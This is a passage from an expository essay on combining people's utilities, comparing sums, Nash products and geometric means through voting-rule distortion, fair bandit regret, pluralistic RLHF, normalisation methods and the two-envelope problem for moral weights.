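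The price is that a ranking doesn't show how strongly anyone prefers one option to another.

### Distortion

Suppose that n agents have non-negative utilities for m alternatives. A rule sees only their rankings, σ, and picks a lottery x over the alternatives. Let W(x, u) be the welfare that x produces if the agents' utilities are u. The distortion of x is

$$D(x,\sigma)=\sup_{u\text{ consistent with }\sigma}\ \frac{\max_y W(y,u)}{W(x,u)}$$

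A distortion of 3 means that some other lottery might be up to three times as good as x. The distortion of a rule is its highest distortion over all possible rankings. W is usually the sum of the agents' expected utilities, but it can also be their geometric mean.

Suppose two agents rank two plans, and A ranks plan X first while B ranks plan Y first. Because the rankings are mirror images, a coin toss is the safest choice under either measure. But B might barely care, or might be indifferent and have ranked Y first arbitrarily. The table shows the worst case for the coin toss under different restrictions on the utilities.

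| Measure of welfare | Restriction on each agent's utilities | A's utilities for X, Y | B's utilities for X, Y | Coin toss | Plan X | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | None | 1, 0 | 0, almost 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum | They add up to 1 | 1, 0 | ½, ½ | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Sum | The highest is 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.33 |
| Geometric mean | None | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.71 | 1 | 1.41 |

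The last three figures match the values Ebadian and colleagues give for the best possible rule with two alternatives. With so few alternatives, the geometric mean has no clear advantage.

The gap grows as alternatives are added. If utilities are unrestricted, picking one of m alternatives at random has a distortion of at most m for the sum, because it picks the best one with probability 1/m. No rule that uses only rankings can do much better. If m agents each have a different favourite, the rule picks at least one of those favourites with probability 1/m or less, and the agent who prefers it may be the only one who cares about the outcome. Rankings alone therefore provide almost no information about which alternative has the largest sum.

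Restricting the utilities helps because it limits how much more one agent can have at stake than another. Boutilier and colleagues proved in 2015 that if each agent's utilities add up to 1, the best achievable distortion still grows at least as fast as √m. Ebadian and colleagues found a rule whose distortion never exceeds 2√m, at most four times the lower bound. Their guarantee also holds if each agent's highest utility is 1, or if every utility is either 0 or 1. Half the time, the rule picks at random from all the alternatives. Otherwise it picks from a committee of √m alternatives, chosen so that most agents rank at least one of them highly.

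For the geometric mean, they proved that the best distortion grows only logarithmically with the number of alternatives, m, even when the agents' utility scales are unrestricted. With about a thousand alternatives, the best distortion is between 5 and 17 for the geometric mean, and between 16 and 63 for the sum with restricted utilities.

### Why the product loses less

Suppose there are ten groups of ten agents. Each agent ranks a private favourite first and an alternative shared by the group second, and gets nothing from any other alternative. Whatever lottery a rule picks, at least one of the ten shared alternatives has a chance of 10 per cent or less. Suppose the ten agents in that group value their shared alternative as highly as their favourites, at 1, while the other ninety agents value only their favourites. The shared alternative then has a total utility of 10, and no other alternative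 has more than 1. The lottery's expected total utility is at most 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, so the rule's distortion for the sum is at least 10/1.9, or about 5.3.

A lottery that gives each private favourite a 0.5 per cent chance and each shared alternative a 5 per cent chance achieves at least half of the best possible geometric mean, whatever the agents' utilities for their top two alternatives. The largest sum comes from an outcome that leaves ninety agents with nothing, which would make the product zero. The best outcome for the product has to give everyone something, so a rule can get close to it by also giving everyone something, without knowing who cares most.

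The general argument starts from the fact that an arithmetic mean is never smaller than a geometric mean:

$$\Big(\prod_i\frac{u_i(y)}{u_i(x)}\Big)^{1/n}\ \le\ \frac1n\sum_i\frac{u_i(y)}{u_i(x)}$$

Each ratio compares an agent's utility from y with the same agent's utility from x, so the unit cancels. Rankings also limit how large the ratio can be. If x gives an agent's top three alternatives a combined chance of 20 per cent, the agent's utility from x is at least a fifth of its utility from its third choice, so the ratio is at most five when y is that choice. Ebadian and colleagues show that there is always a lottery for which the average of these limits is at most on the order of log m.

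This is an advantage for someone who already wants to maximise the product, but it isn't evidence that the product gives better outcomes, because distortion compares each objective only with its own maximum. Maximising the product ignores how much is at stake for each agent, as in Pearce's example of the five children, so it loses less when that information is missing. The result also assumes that no alternative leaves anyone below zero, which we can't confirm from rankings.

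Someone who wants to maximise the sum could ask agents for a few of their utilities as well as their rankings. Ebadian and colleagues cite a proof by Amanatidis and others that the distortion then no longer has to grow with m. The number of questions per agent grows only as the square of log m. But this again assumes normalised utilities, so the comparison between agents still depends on a convention.

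### Estimated utilities near zero

Instead of rankings, the chooser might have numerical estimates of everyone's utilities, with some error. How much the error matters depends on the objective.

Suppose that nine agents have a utility of 1 and the tenth has a utility of 0, which we mistakenly estimate as 0.001. The error raises the arithmetic mean by 0.0001 and the product by 0.001. It raises the geometric mean from 0 to 0.50, because the tenth root of 0.001 is about 0.5. In general, if one of N agents has utility u and the others have 1, the geometric mean changes with u at the rate

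$$\frac{d}{du}\,u^{1/N}=\frac1N\,u^{-(N-1)/N}$$

which grows without limit as u approaches 0. An agent who gets almost nothing is the one whose utility we most need to know accurately.

The effect on learning can be seen in a standard problem called the multi-armed bandit. In each of T rounds, a learner picks a lottery over K options, draws an option from it, and observes what each agent gets from that option. The learner's regret is the total amount by which its lotteries fall short of the best one, measured by the objective it is maximising. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

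Hossain, Micha and Shah showed in 2021 that when the objective is the plain product, regret need only grow as √T. Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo (2024), in *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization*, studied the geometric mean and found that regret grows as

$$T^{(N-1)/N}$$

apart from logarithmic factors and the number of options. They also proved that no algorithm can improve on this dependence on T. For two agents it is the same as √T. For ten agents and a million rounds, T to the power 0.9 is about 250,000, compared with 1,000 for √T.

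This happens because the two objectives score mistakes differently, even though the same lottery maximises both if the agents' average utilities stay the same over time. In the example behind the lower bound, every agent but one gets 1 from every option. The remaining agent gets nothing from any option except one, which gives it an average utility of K/T, or 0.00001 with ten options and a million rounds. If this utility comes as an occasional 1 among many 0s, a learner that tries all the options equally will see about one success in the million rounds. It can't find the good option in time, so it can do little better than choose at random.

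| Lottery | Last agent's average utility | Product | Geometric mean of ten agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the good option | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.316 |
| All ten options equally | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.251 |
| Loss over a million rounds | 9 | 9 | 65,000 |

The learner makes the same choices in both columns. Its regret is 9 on one scale and 65,000 on the other, so a smaller regret bound for the product doesn't mean that someone who maximises the product learns faster. The last agent gets a tenth of what it could have had, a loss that shows up in the geometric mean but looks negligible in the product.

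With many agents, the product can be so small that regret stays low even when the learner fails. Suppose the best lottery gives each of ten agents a utility of ½. The product is then about 0.001, which is the most the learner can lose in a round. After 500,000 rounds, even a learner that has learned nothing has a regret of at most 488, below √T, which is about 707. *An Efficient Algorithm for Fair Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandit with Low Regret* (2022), which tests a faster method for the product, also notes that the regret in each round can't exceed the optimal product. In its experiments, the regret of the earlier algorithm by Hossain and colleagues still looks almost linear after 500,000 rounds.

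The product of utilities can also become very large. In *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022), each agent collects rewards over an episode of H steps, so the product for n agents scales as H to the power n, and regret also grows exponentially with n. Zhang and colleagues prefer the geometric mean as a learning objective because taking the nth root removes this dependence on the units.

Zhang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T, for either the product or the geometric mean, if utilities can change arbitrarily from round to round and the learner sees only the results of the option it chose. They construct two situations in which one option benefits an agent 40 per cent of the time and another benefits it 50 per cent of the time. The situations differ only in how often both options would have benefited the agent in the same round.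 A learner that sees one option at a time can't tell them apart, yet the best lottery gives the first option a 20 per cent chance in one and about 31 per cent in the other. Maximising the sum would require only the 40 and 50 per cent figures. If the learner sees what every option would have given each agent, regret of about √T is possible again.

*Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026) studies a learner that maximises Nash welfare using only comparisons between pairs of options, and proves a regret bound whose main term grows as T to the power ⅔. *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (2026) takes the geometric mean of rewards over rounds, so that no round goes too badly, and despite its title doesn't aggregate the preferences of different agents.

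### Ranking policies by how many others they beat

Alamdari and colleagues apply their view of what a rule should need to AI systems that act over many steps. A policy specifies what the system does in each situation. Several people evaluate the policies by different reward functions, but the system can follow only one policy. In principle, each person could rank all the policies and vote, but there are far too many policies to rank.

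One solution is to represent each policy by how often it leads to each combination of situation and action. The possible policies form a solid shape in a space of many dimensions. A policy's rank for a given person is the fraction of the shape's volume made up of policies that the person likes no better than that one. This fraction stays the same if we change the zero or the unit of the person's rewards, and a computer can estimate it by sampling policies at random.

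Alamdari and colleagues adapt several voting rules to these fractions. The Borda rule maximises their sum, while the max-quantile rule maximises the smallest. Approval rules count the people for whom a policy beats at least 80 or 90 per cent of the others. The researchers also prove that there is always a policy with a fraction of at least 1/e, or about 37 per cent, for everyone.

They tested the rules in a simulation where the system can inspect only one of five warehouses at a time. Uninspected warehouses may become risky and then have an incident. Each agent cares about certain warehouses, and the simulation draws the size of each agent's penalties at random. The table compares the policies, with each agent's result rescaled to run from 0 for its worst policy to 1 for its best. A lower Gini index means more equal results, and Nash welfare is the geometric mean of those results.

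| Rule | Gini, 5 agents with one warehouse each | Nash welfare, same 5 agents | Gini, 10 agents with random warehouses | Nash welfare, same 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum of rewards | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Largest minimum reward | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Approval at 80% | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Approval at 90% | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Borda | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
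| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

With five agents, the sum almost ignores one of them. That is a fault if the sizes of the penalties are an accident of notation, but not if they reflect a real comparison between the agents. In that second case, a measure that first puts everyone on a 0-to-1 scale will give the sum a lower score for weighing the agents correctly. The experiment also doesn't test the product as a rule. A policy that maximised the product would have the highest possible Nash welfare by definition, so the figures show only that voting rules can achieve high Nash welfare without using the product.

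Volume-based ranks depend on which policies are possible, so removing policies that nobody would choose can change the Borda winner. This violates Nash's fourth axiom.

### Training on many people's preferences

Developers of language models often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, the developers fit a reward model that predicts these choices, and they then train the language model to produce answers with high predicted rewards. The usual reward model assumes that someone chooses answer x over answer y with probability

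$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(u(x)-u(y))}}$$

In the Bradley–Terry model, a large β means people nearly always choose the answer they like better, even if the difference is small.

Under this model, choices reveal more than a ranking does, because someone who chooses x 99 per cent of the time must prefer it more strongly than someone who chooses it 60 per cent of the time. But this comparison assumes that β is the same for both people. If it isn't, someone who chooses carelessly will look like someone with little at stake. Assuming a shared β is therefore an interpersonal comparison, much like Argenziano and Gilboa's use of the smallest difference a person can notice.

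Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, object to fitting one reward model to everybody's choices. Suppose that half the users value three answers L, M and R at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half value them at 0, ½ and 1. In the pooled data, each answer wins half of its comparisons, so nothing marks out M as a compromise. If the developers keep track of which group made each choice, they can estimate two reward functions and then choose how to combine them. The product and the minimum both select M. The sum is the same for all three answers. (If lotteries are allowed, the product of expected utilities rates a coin toss between L and R as highly as M.)

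Zhong and colleagues prove the same error bound whether the objective is the average, the geometric mean or the minimum. With n comparisons per group, the loss shrinks roughly as 1/√n. They avoid the geometric mean's problems near zero by adding a constant to every reward, large enough to keep all rewards safely positive.

The constant cancels out of every comparison, so no amount of data can tell the developers what it should be. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that it can change which policy is best. For example, lower the value of M to 0.4 for both groups. With no constant, the product is 0.16 for M and 0 for L. If we add 1 to every reward, the product is 1.96 for M and 2 for L, so M loses. As the constant C grows,

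$$\log(C+r)\approx\log C+\frac rC$$

and maximising the product becomes the same as maximising the sum. The constant makes the geometric mean easier to estimate partly by making it behave more like an arithmetic mean.

In a simulation with 24 groups of users, their method came closer to the best geometric mean than pooling everyone's choices did. More data did little to help the pooled reward models because a single reward function couldn't describe the three clusters of preferences the researchers built in.

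In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) evaluate standard training methods by average utility, the utilitarian criterion. They assume that every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that all users have the same β. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the model it produces.

Some distortion is unavoidable even with unlimited data. Suppose that β is 5, that 20 per cent of users value one answer at 1 and all the others at 0, and that the remaining 80 per cent value that answer at 0 and all the others at 0.1. When users compare that answer with any other, the minority chooses it about 99 per cent of the time, and the majority chooses the other about 62 per cent of the time. The minority's answer therefore wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, as every other answer does. If each user makes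 only one comparison and there are many answers, no method can reliably identify the minority's answer, even though its average utility is 0.2 and that of the others is 0.08.

No method that gets one comparison per user can guarantee a distortion below about β/2, and RLHF can't guarantee one below about β when β is large. RLHF's distortion can be far higher when developers require the trained model to stay close to the original one, as they usually do. Suppose that β is 10 and there are three answers, P, Q and R. Nearly all users value them at 0.1, 0 and 1 respectively, but two users in ten thousand value Q at 1 and the others at 0. R is the best answer, but the original model almost never gives it, so training can only shift the model between P and Q. If nearly all the comparisons involve R, both P and Q lose almost every time. Q's few supporters give it a slightly better record, so RLHF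 favours Q over P, although P's average utility is 500 times as high.

This example depends on comparisons between answers that are very different from those the model normally gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the comparisons use the model's own answers, so the 500 illustrates the risk of mismatched data and is not an estimate of what happens in practice.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee, about β/2, even when the model has to stay close to the original. Despite its name, the method is unrelated to the Nash product. It is based on a game in which two players each choose a lottery over answers, and each tries to have its answer preferred to the other's. The trained model uses an equilibrium strategy of this game, which is a lottery that no other lottery beats on average. Gölz and colleagues' result therefore describes how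 well this equilibrium approximates the arithmetic mean. If sixty of a hundred guests want tea and forty want coffee, the equilibrium is to serve tea every time, whereas maximizing the Nash product means serving tea with probability 0.6.

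## Whether an unknown scale is a reason to multiply

An observer who adds utilities can replace an uncertain weight with its mean, but the mean depends on whose unit the observer uses. In the machine-time example, suppose that k, the value of the hour to B divided by its value to A, is equally likely to be 4 or ¼. In A's units, the hour is worth 1 to A and an average of 2.125 to B, so the observer gives B the whole hour. In B's units, the hour is worth 1 to B and either ¼ or 4 to A, which also averages 2.125, so the observer gives A the whole hour.

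Maximizing the product gives each agent half an hour in either unit, because a factor multiplying all of B's utilities cancels whether or not it is known. The geometric mean of 4 and ¼ is 1, which also favours neither agent. These results don't by themselves show that anyone who doesn't know the scale should multiply.

The two sums conflict because the average of the reciprocals isn't the reciprocal of the average. For any positive k that isn't certain,

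$$E\!\left[\frac1k\right]>\frac{1}{E[k]}$$

since the curve 1/k bends upwards. In the example, the left side is 2.125 and the right side is about 0.47. Two observers can therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about the exchange rate.

### Which unit stays the same

The calculation has the same form as the two-envelope paradox. One envelope contains twice as much money as another, and you pick one at random. If yours contains x, the other contains 2x or x/2 with equal chances, which averages 1.25x, so it seems that you should swap. But after you swap, the same argument implies that you should swap back.

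Ackermans (2025), in *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*, attributes the error in one version of the argument for swapping to its unit, x, which is the amount in the envelope you hold. Suppose the envelopes contain $50 and $100. Swapping gains or loses you $50. The argument counts the gain as x and the loss as only x/2, because x is $50 when you gain and $100 when you lose.

A unit that varies can still be safe to use. Ackermans's condition, ratio commensurability, requires us to divide the possibilities into cases. Within each case, every option must be worth a fixed number of units, and the expected size of the unit must be the same in all the cases. If an option is worth aᵢ units in case i, which has probability pᵢ, and the unit has expected size z in every case, then the option's expected value is

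$$\sum_i p_i\,a_i\,z=z\sum_i p_i\,a_i$$

and counting units ranks the options correctly. The total in the two envelopes meets the condition, because it is the same whichever envelope you hold. Each envelope contains an average of half the total, so there is no reason to swap.

In the machine's case, the odds on k don't determine which unit meets the condition. Suppose there is a common unit of well-being. The table shows three sets of beliefs about what the hour is worth in that unit, each of which makes k equally likely to be 4 or ¼.

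| What stays the same | Value to A and B if k = 4 | Value to A and B if k = ¼ | Mean value to A | Mean value to B | Who gets the hour under the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to A | 1 and 4 | 1 and ¼ | 1 | 2.125 | B |
| Value to B | ¼ and 1 | 4 and 1 | 2.125 | 1 | A |
| Combined value | 1 and 4 | 4 and 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Either |

So the calculation in A's units is correct for an observer who knows what the hour is worth to A and is unsure only about B. The paradox appears when we describe the observer's beliefs by the ratio alone. Maximizing the product gives each agent half an hour in all three rows, even the top one, where B would on average get more than twice as much from the hour as A would.

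### Two elephants and a human

Brian Tomasik applies the puzzle to ethics in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering. One human and two elephants are about to suffer a brief pain, and you can spare either the human or both elephants. You think there is a 50% chance that all animals count equally and a 50% chance that they count in proportion to their number of neurons. In the example, an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human. Helping the elephants is then either twice or half as good as helping the human, which averages to 1.25 times as good, so you should help the elephants. But helping the human is also either half or twice as good as helping the elephants, so by the same calculation you should help the human.

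Tomasik thinks that whether the puzzle has a solution depends on what you are unsure about. If you have decided that a certain kind of brain activity matters, and have measured it in humans but not yet in elephants, your uncertainty is factual. You have one utility function, on which the human counts for 1 and the two elephants are equally likely to count for ½ or 2. The elephants therefore have the higher expected value, 1.25 to 1.

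If you know all the facts about the brains but are unsure how much to care about each, your uncertainty is moral. You then have two utility functions, and nothing determines the unit of one relative to the other. Multiplying every number in the neuron-counting view by 1,000 doesn't change which option is best under that view, but the averaged calculation now favors the human by 500.5 to 251. Tomasik concludes that this is the problem of interpersonal comparisons again, with two moral views in place of two people. He would rather treat the views as factions that bargain over how to use resources.

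If the factions used the Nash product, with helping nobody as the disagreement point, and helped the elephants with probability q, they would maximise

$$(1+q)\left(1-\frac q2\right)$$

This is largest at q = ½, so they would toss a coin, which is a reasonable compromise between two views that have no common unit. If the uncertainty is factual, though, there is nobody to bargain with, and helping the elephants does more expected good. Tossing a coin would then repeat the mistake of the host who serves tea with probability 0.6.

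In *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, Michael St. Jules (2024) argues that much of our uncertainty about animals is factual. We know how bad pain is from feeling it. Learning that the brain has 86 billion neurons instead of 100 billion wouldn't make a headache seem any milder. We can therefore hold the value of human experience fixed and ask how much of the same thing other animals have.

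The choice of unit can reverse which of two options is better, as St. Jules shows with an example from the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky. Suppose a chicken's interests are equally likely to count 1 per cent as much as a human's or not at all. In human units, a chicken counts for 0.5 per cent of a human on average, so helping 300,000 chickens is better than helping 1,000 humans. In chicken units, a human counts for either 100 chickens or an astronomical number of them, so the average is enormous and helping the humans is much better.

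St. Jules recognises that people know more than one unit directly. Someone may be unsure whether a certain pain matters twice or half as much as a certain frustrated desire, so the two-envelope calculation comes up again within a single person. St. Jules would do the calculation separately with each of these as the reference point. If nothing connects the reference points, we would need a method that doesn't compare them, such as bargaining between factions.

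The unit also depends on who is calculating. St. Jules imagines intelligent aliens who know their own suffering directly and are unsure how ours compares. They and we could assign the same probability to every possible ratio between their suffering and ours, yet each side would give the other more weight than the other gives itself. In the machine example, A would calculate that B should get the hour, and B would calculate that A should. St. Jules doesn't find such disagreements objectionable, because each side has evidence about its own experience that the other lacks. But an outside arbitrator has no such evidence about either agent, and so has no reason to prefer one agent's unit.

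### Averaging exchange rates

The arbitrator could instead average k geometrically, which gives consistent answers in both units. Currency traders face a similar problem, known as Siegel's paradox. If the future exchange rate is uncertain, a contract signed today can't set both the price of a euro in dollars and the price of a dollar in euros at their arithmetic means.

Mallahi-Karai and Safari (2018), in *Future Exchange Rates and Siegel's Paradox*, look for a rule M that combines two equally likely rates, e₁ and e₂, into one. They require that the order of the rates makes no difference. Replacing euros with cents must change the result by the same factor as it changes the rates, and reversing the direction of exchange must give the reciprocal. Only the geometric mean meets all three conditions. The reciprocals 1/e₁ and 1/e₂ are just e₂ and e₁ divided by e₁e₂, so

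$$\frac{1}{M(e_1,e_2)}=M\!\left(\frac1{e_1},\frac1{e_2}\right)=\frac{M(e_2,e_1)}{e_1e_2}=\frac{M(e_1,e_2)}{e_1e_2}$$

and M must be the square root of e₁e₂. With three or more possible rates, other averages also meet the conditions, including the median.

This is a way to choose a weight, and someone who uses it still adds utilities. It is easy to confuse with multiplying them because both methods involve a geometric mean and both treat A and B alike when k is 4 or ¼. The two methods give different results if we change the 4 to a 5.

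| Possible values of k | Sum in A's units | Sum in B's units | Sum with the geometric mean of k | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ or 4 | All to B | All to A | Any division | Half each |
| ¼ or 5 | All to B | All to A | All to B | Half each |

The geometric mean of ¼ and 5 is about 1.12, which is high enough that maximizing the sum gives B everything. Averaging exchange rates geometrically therefore does not protect against an agent with a large scale.

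Using the geometric mean as the exchange rate also doesn't maximise the expected total. Mallahi-Karai and Safari point out that a geometric mean equals an arithmetic mean with altered probabilities. In the example, 1 = 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × ¼, so an observer using A's units acts as if k = 4 had a 20 per cent chance. In B's units, the same exchange rate implies an 80 per cent chance, and the observer believes neither figure. The geometric mean also fails when a value could be zero. If there is even a one-in-a-million chance that chickens don't count at all, the geometric mean of their weight is zero.

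Multiplying utilities removes an unknown scale only if the same unknown factor applies to an agent's utilities under every hypothesis. The villager from earlier is equally likely to be a farmer, for whom the east road is better by 10, or a commuter, for whom the west road is better by 1. If we average over these possibilities before multiplying across villagers, we have to compare the farmer's units with the commuter's. We can avoid this by giving each possible villager a separate factor in the product. But if this is the only villager, the product is then highest for a coin toss between the roads, whether the east road is better for the farmer by 10 or by 10,000.

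### Normalising and then adding

Another remedy is to keep the sum and choose the units by a fixed procedure. Relative utilitarianism rescales each agent's utilities so that the worst outcome gets 0 and the best gets 1, then adds them. Dhillon and Mertens derived this rule from axioms in 1999. Brandl's *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) extends their result to agents who disagree about probabilities, in which case the group also averages their beliefs.

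Brandl's result relies mainly on two axioms. Under the first, monotonicity, if a group is indifferent between two acts and someone who prefers one of them joins, the larger group prefers that act too, provided that differences in belief don't affect the comparison. The second is that a group of one has its member's preferences. Together, they make the group's utility function a weighted sum of its members' utility functions. Each weight can depend only on that agent's own preferences.

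The other axiom, independence of redundant actions, resembles Nash's fourth axiom but is weaker. If for every possible act, some act in a smaller set is exactly as good for everyone, then the group's ranking of the acts in the smaller set must depend only on the agents' preferences among those acts. Each agent's utilities have the same range over the smaller set, since it contains equivalents of the agent's best and worst acts. Brandl proves that the weights on the 0-to-1 scale then can't depend on the agents' preferences, and treating the agents symmetrically makes the weights equal.

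In the machine example, normalising makes each agent's utility for the hour run from 0 to 1, so every division has the same total, whatever k is. When the agents have diminishing returns, the normalised sum can be highest at a particular compromise. In Lerner's problem, √x and 2√x become the same function after rescaling, so maximising the normalised sum gives each person 50 pounds, as maximising the product does.

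Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, argue for equalising the variance instead of the range. They mainly discuss someone who is unsure which moral theory is true, but also apply the method to people. Their standard, "equal say", is that equally probable theories should have equal influence on decisions.

Range normalisation does badly by this standard when one theory divides acts into just two groups. Sophie is 99 per cent confident in a utilitarian theory on which the worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1 per cent confident in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. Giving the two theories equal ranges makes one lie as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so Sophie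 must tell the truth.

The reason for choosing variance is geometric. We can treat a theory's scores for n options as the coordinates of a point. A theory that gives every option the same score has no influence, so we can measure influence by the distance to the nearest point with equal coordinates. With ū as the average score, this distance is

$$\min_c\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^n(u_j-c)^2}=\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^n(u_j-\bar u)^2}$$

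which is proportional to the standard deviation. Equal distances therefore mean equal variances.

Equalising variances can scale utilities differently from equalising ranges. Suppose A gives a utility of 1 to five of ten options and 0 to the rest, while B gives 1 to one option, 0 to another and ½ to the other eight. Their ranges are equal, but the standard deviations are 0.5 for A and about 0.22 for B, so equalising the variances multiplies B's utilities by about 2.2 relative to A's.

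This argument relies on the ordinary measure of distance, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that another natural measure would support equal ranges. Their second argument starts from complete uncertainty about how someone's confidence is divided among theories. A small increase in confidence in any theory should then improve the expected decision by the same amount, as that theory measures improvement. If we use the same scale to choose acts and to measure improvement, only equal variances achieve this. If we count only how often the extra confidence changes the decision, we get a different rule, based on the average difference between two options.

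Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the problem with them, is less satisfied. He writes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that the work failed in a certain sense, because it didn't produce a clear winner among methods that normalise each utility function separately. He contrasts these with collective methods, in which each agent's scale also depends on the other agents' utilities. The Nash product is a collective method, since its implicit weights depend on the bargain it selects.

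Any such method also needs a set of options over which to measure the range or variance. If we use only the options available now, we lose information about stakes. In Pearce's example, each of the five children would have a range of 1 between the two alternatives, and the sum would favour the extra toys over the fifth child's life. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore normalise over all the choices that someone might face. On that scale, dying can count for far more than losing a toy. But few people know how their present options compare with all the others they might face.

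### A deal that one side would refuse

In Treutlein's case against variance normalisation, two players each choose between two actions, and one ends up with −1 and the other with 3. If both pursue their own goals, each gets 0. Player 1 can raise player 2's utility by 3 by lowering its own by 1. Player 2 has nothing to offer in return, because its alternative action would lower player 1's utility by another 3 and its own by 1.

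Across the four combinations of actions, the two players' utilities have the same variance and the same range. Normalising by either measure therefore leaves their relative weights unchanged, and maximising the sum requires player 1 to make the sacrifice. Player 1 would refuse, since 0 is the best it can get from any combination.

The example shows that the normalised sum can require a sacrifice that player 1 would refuse. It doesn't show that the rule divides the gains from cooperation unfairly, because no deal here could benefit player 1. Requiring such a sacrifice is a serious fault in a rule for voluntary cooperation between distant agents, which was Treutlein's subject. But an arbitrator who could impose the outcome and believed that the utilities were in a common unit might accept a loss of 1 for a gain of 3.

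A normalised sum can also leave someone worse off when both players could gain. Suppose players 1 and 2 can agree on plan P, which gives them 1 each, or plan Q, which gives them −1 and 3. If they don't agree, both get 0. A third plan, R, gives them −9 and 0, and neither player would ever propose it. The table shows each plan's total after we set no agreement at 0 and divide each player's utilities by their range or standard deviation.

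| Options used to set the scale | Range: P | Range: Q | Standard deviation: P | Standard deviation: Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement, P and Q | 0.83 | 0.50 | 2.03 | 1.18 |
| No agreement, P, Q and R | 0.43 | 0.90 | 1.07 | 2.20 |

Without R, both methods select P. Adding R stretches player 1's scale so much that a loss of 1 counts for little, and both methods switch to Q. The Nash product still selects P. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), which studies artificial agents that act on several moral theories, also finds that a variance-based rule can violate independence of irrelevant alternatives.

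We could repair the normalised sum by ruling out anything that leaves a player worse off than no agreement. With R available, it would then select an even lottery between P and Q, which gives the players expected utilities of 0 and 2. Player 1 would have no reason to refuse, but player 2 would get the whole gain. Anyone who objects to this result needs a view about how to divide the gains, as well as the requirement that both players consent.

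### When there is a common unit

Suppose that A and B both use the machine to look for medical treatments, and the observer wants to save as many lives as possible. Lives are then a common unit, even if nobody knows how many an hour on the machine will save. If A would save one life and B would save either 4 or ¼ with equal chances, giving B the whole hour saves 2.125 lives on average, compared with about 1.56 if they split it equally.

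People disagree about whether well-being has a common unit of this kind. Pivato models both possibilities in *Risky social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*. In one model, some comparisons between people have no answer, and in the other, they all have answers that the planner doesn't know.

If Harsanyi is right that psychological facts determine how much each person gains, uncertainty about k is like uncertainty about the number of lives. The observer should estimate the value of the hour to A and to B separately, then add the estimates. If the observer has the same evidence about both agents, the estimates will be equal and, as in Lerner's problem, the sum will permit the even split that the product recommends. The sum no longer permits that split once the evidence suggests that the hour is worth more to one agent.

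If there is no fact about k, a probability for k = 4 is meaningless, and so is the mean of 2.125. This is a good reason not to add the utilities without rescaling them, but it doesn't favour the product over normalised sums or the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which don't need a common unit either. The choice among them has to depend on other questions, such as whether everyone must consent and whether unused options should matter.

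Letting people pay each other, as Nash suggested, can create a common unit. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* notes that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution then gives the same result as Nash's, if both people can afford to pay for any change they want. But the unit is money, and how much people are willing to pay depends on their wealth as well as on how much they benefit.

Comparisons may also be real but imprecise. If every reasonable comparison puts k between 2 and 10, adding gives B the hour for every value in that range, so the observer doesn't need to know the exact one. If the reasonable values run from ¼ to 4, adding gives the hour to A for some and to B for others. The observer then needs another rule, and multiplying, which splits the hour evenly, is one candidate.

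## Whether to settle before or after the uncertainty is resolved

Anyone who multiplies utilities also has to decide when to multiply them. If a fair coin determines whether A and B get utilities of (1, 0) or (0, 1), the product of their expected utilities is ¼, but the expected product is 0. The sum is 1 either way. For any two uncertain utilities X and Y,

$$E[X+Y]=E[X]+E[Y]$$

but E[XY] equals E[X]E[Y] only when X and Y are uncorrelated. Here they are as far from that as possible, since one agent wins exactly when the other loses.

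One could go further and take a geometric mean over the outcomes of a gamble. Harwood, in *Geometric Averaging in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that we should consider doing so in ethical decisions, but also describes a case against it by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a thousand people will die unless you act. You can save one of them, picked at random, or take a 1 per cent chance of saving them all. The geometric average of the number of lives saved is 1 for the first option and 0 for the second, because the second may save nobody. But each person has a 0.1 per cent chance of surviving under the first option and a 1 per cent chance under the second, so all thousand would choose the second. The product of their expected utilities is also higher under the second. This gives someone who multiplies across people a good reason to take an ordinary average over outcomes first.

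### One hour and two kinds of work

Suppose A and B will share an hour of machine time tomorrow. The hour is worth 1 to B. A's work is equally likely to be ordinary, in which case the hour is worth 1 to A, or urgent, in which case it is worth 4. Both agents will know which it is before the hour starts. If x is A's utility and y is B's, the best they can do in the two cases is

$$x+y=1\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac x4+y=1$$

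The 4 compares two of A's own gains, so nobody has to compare A with B.

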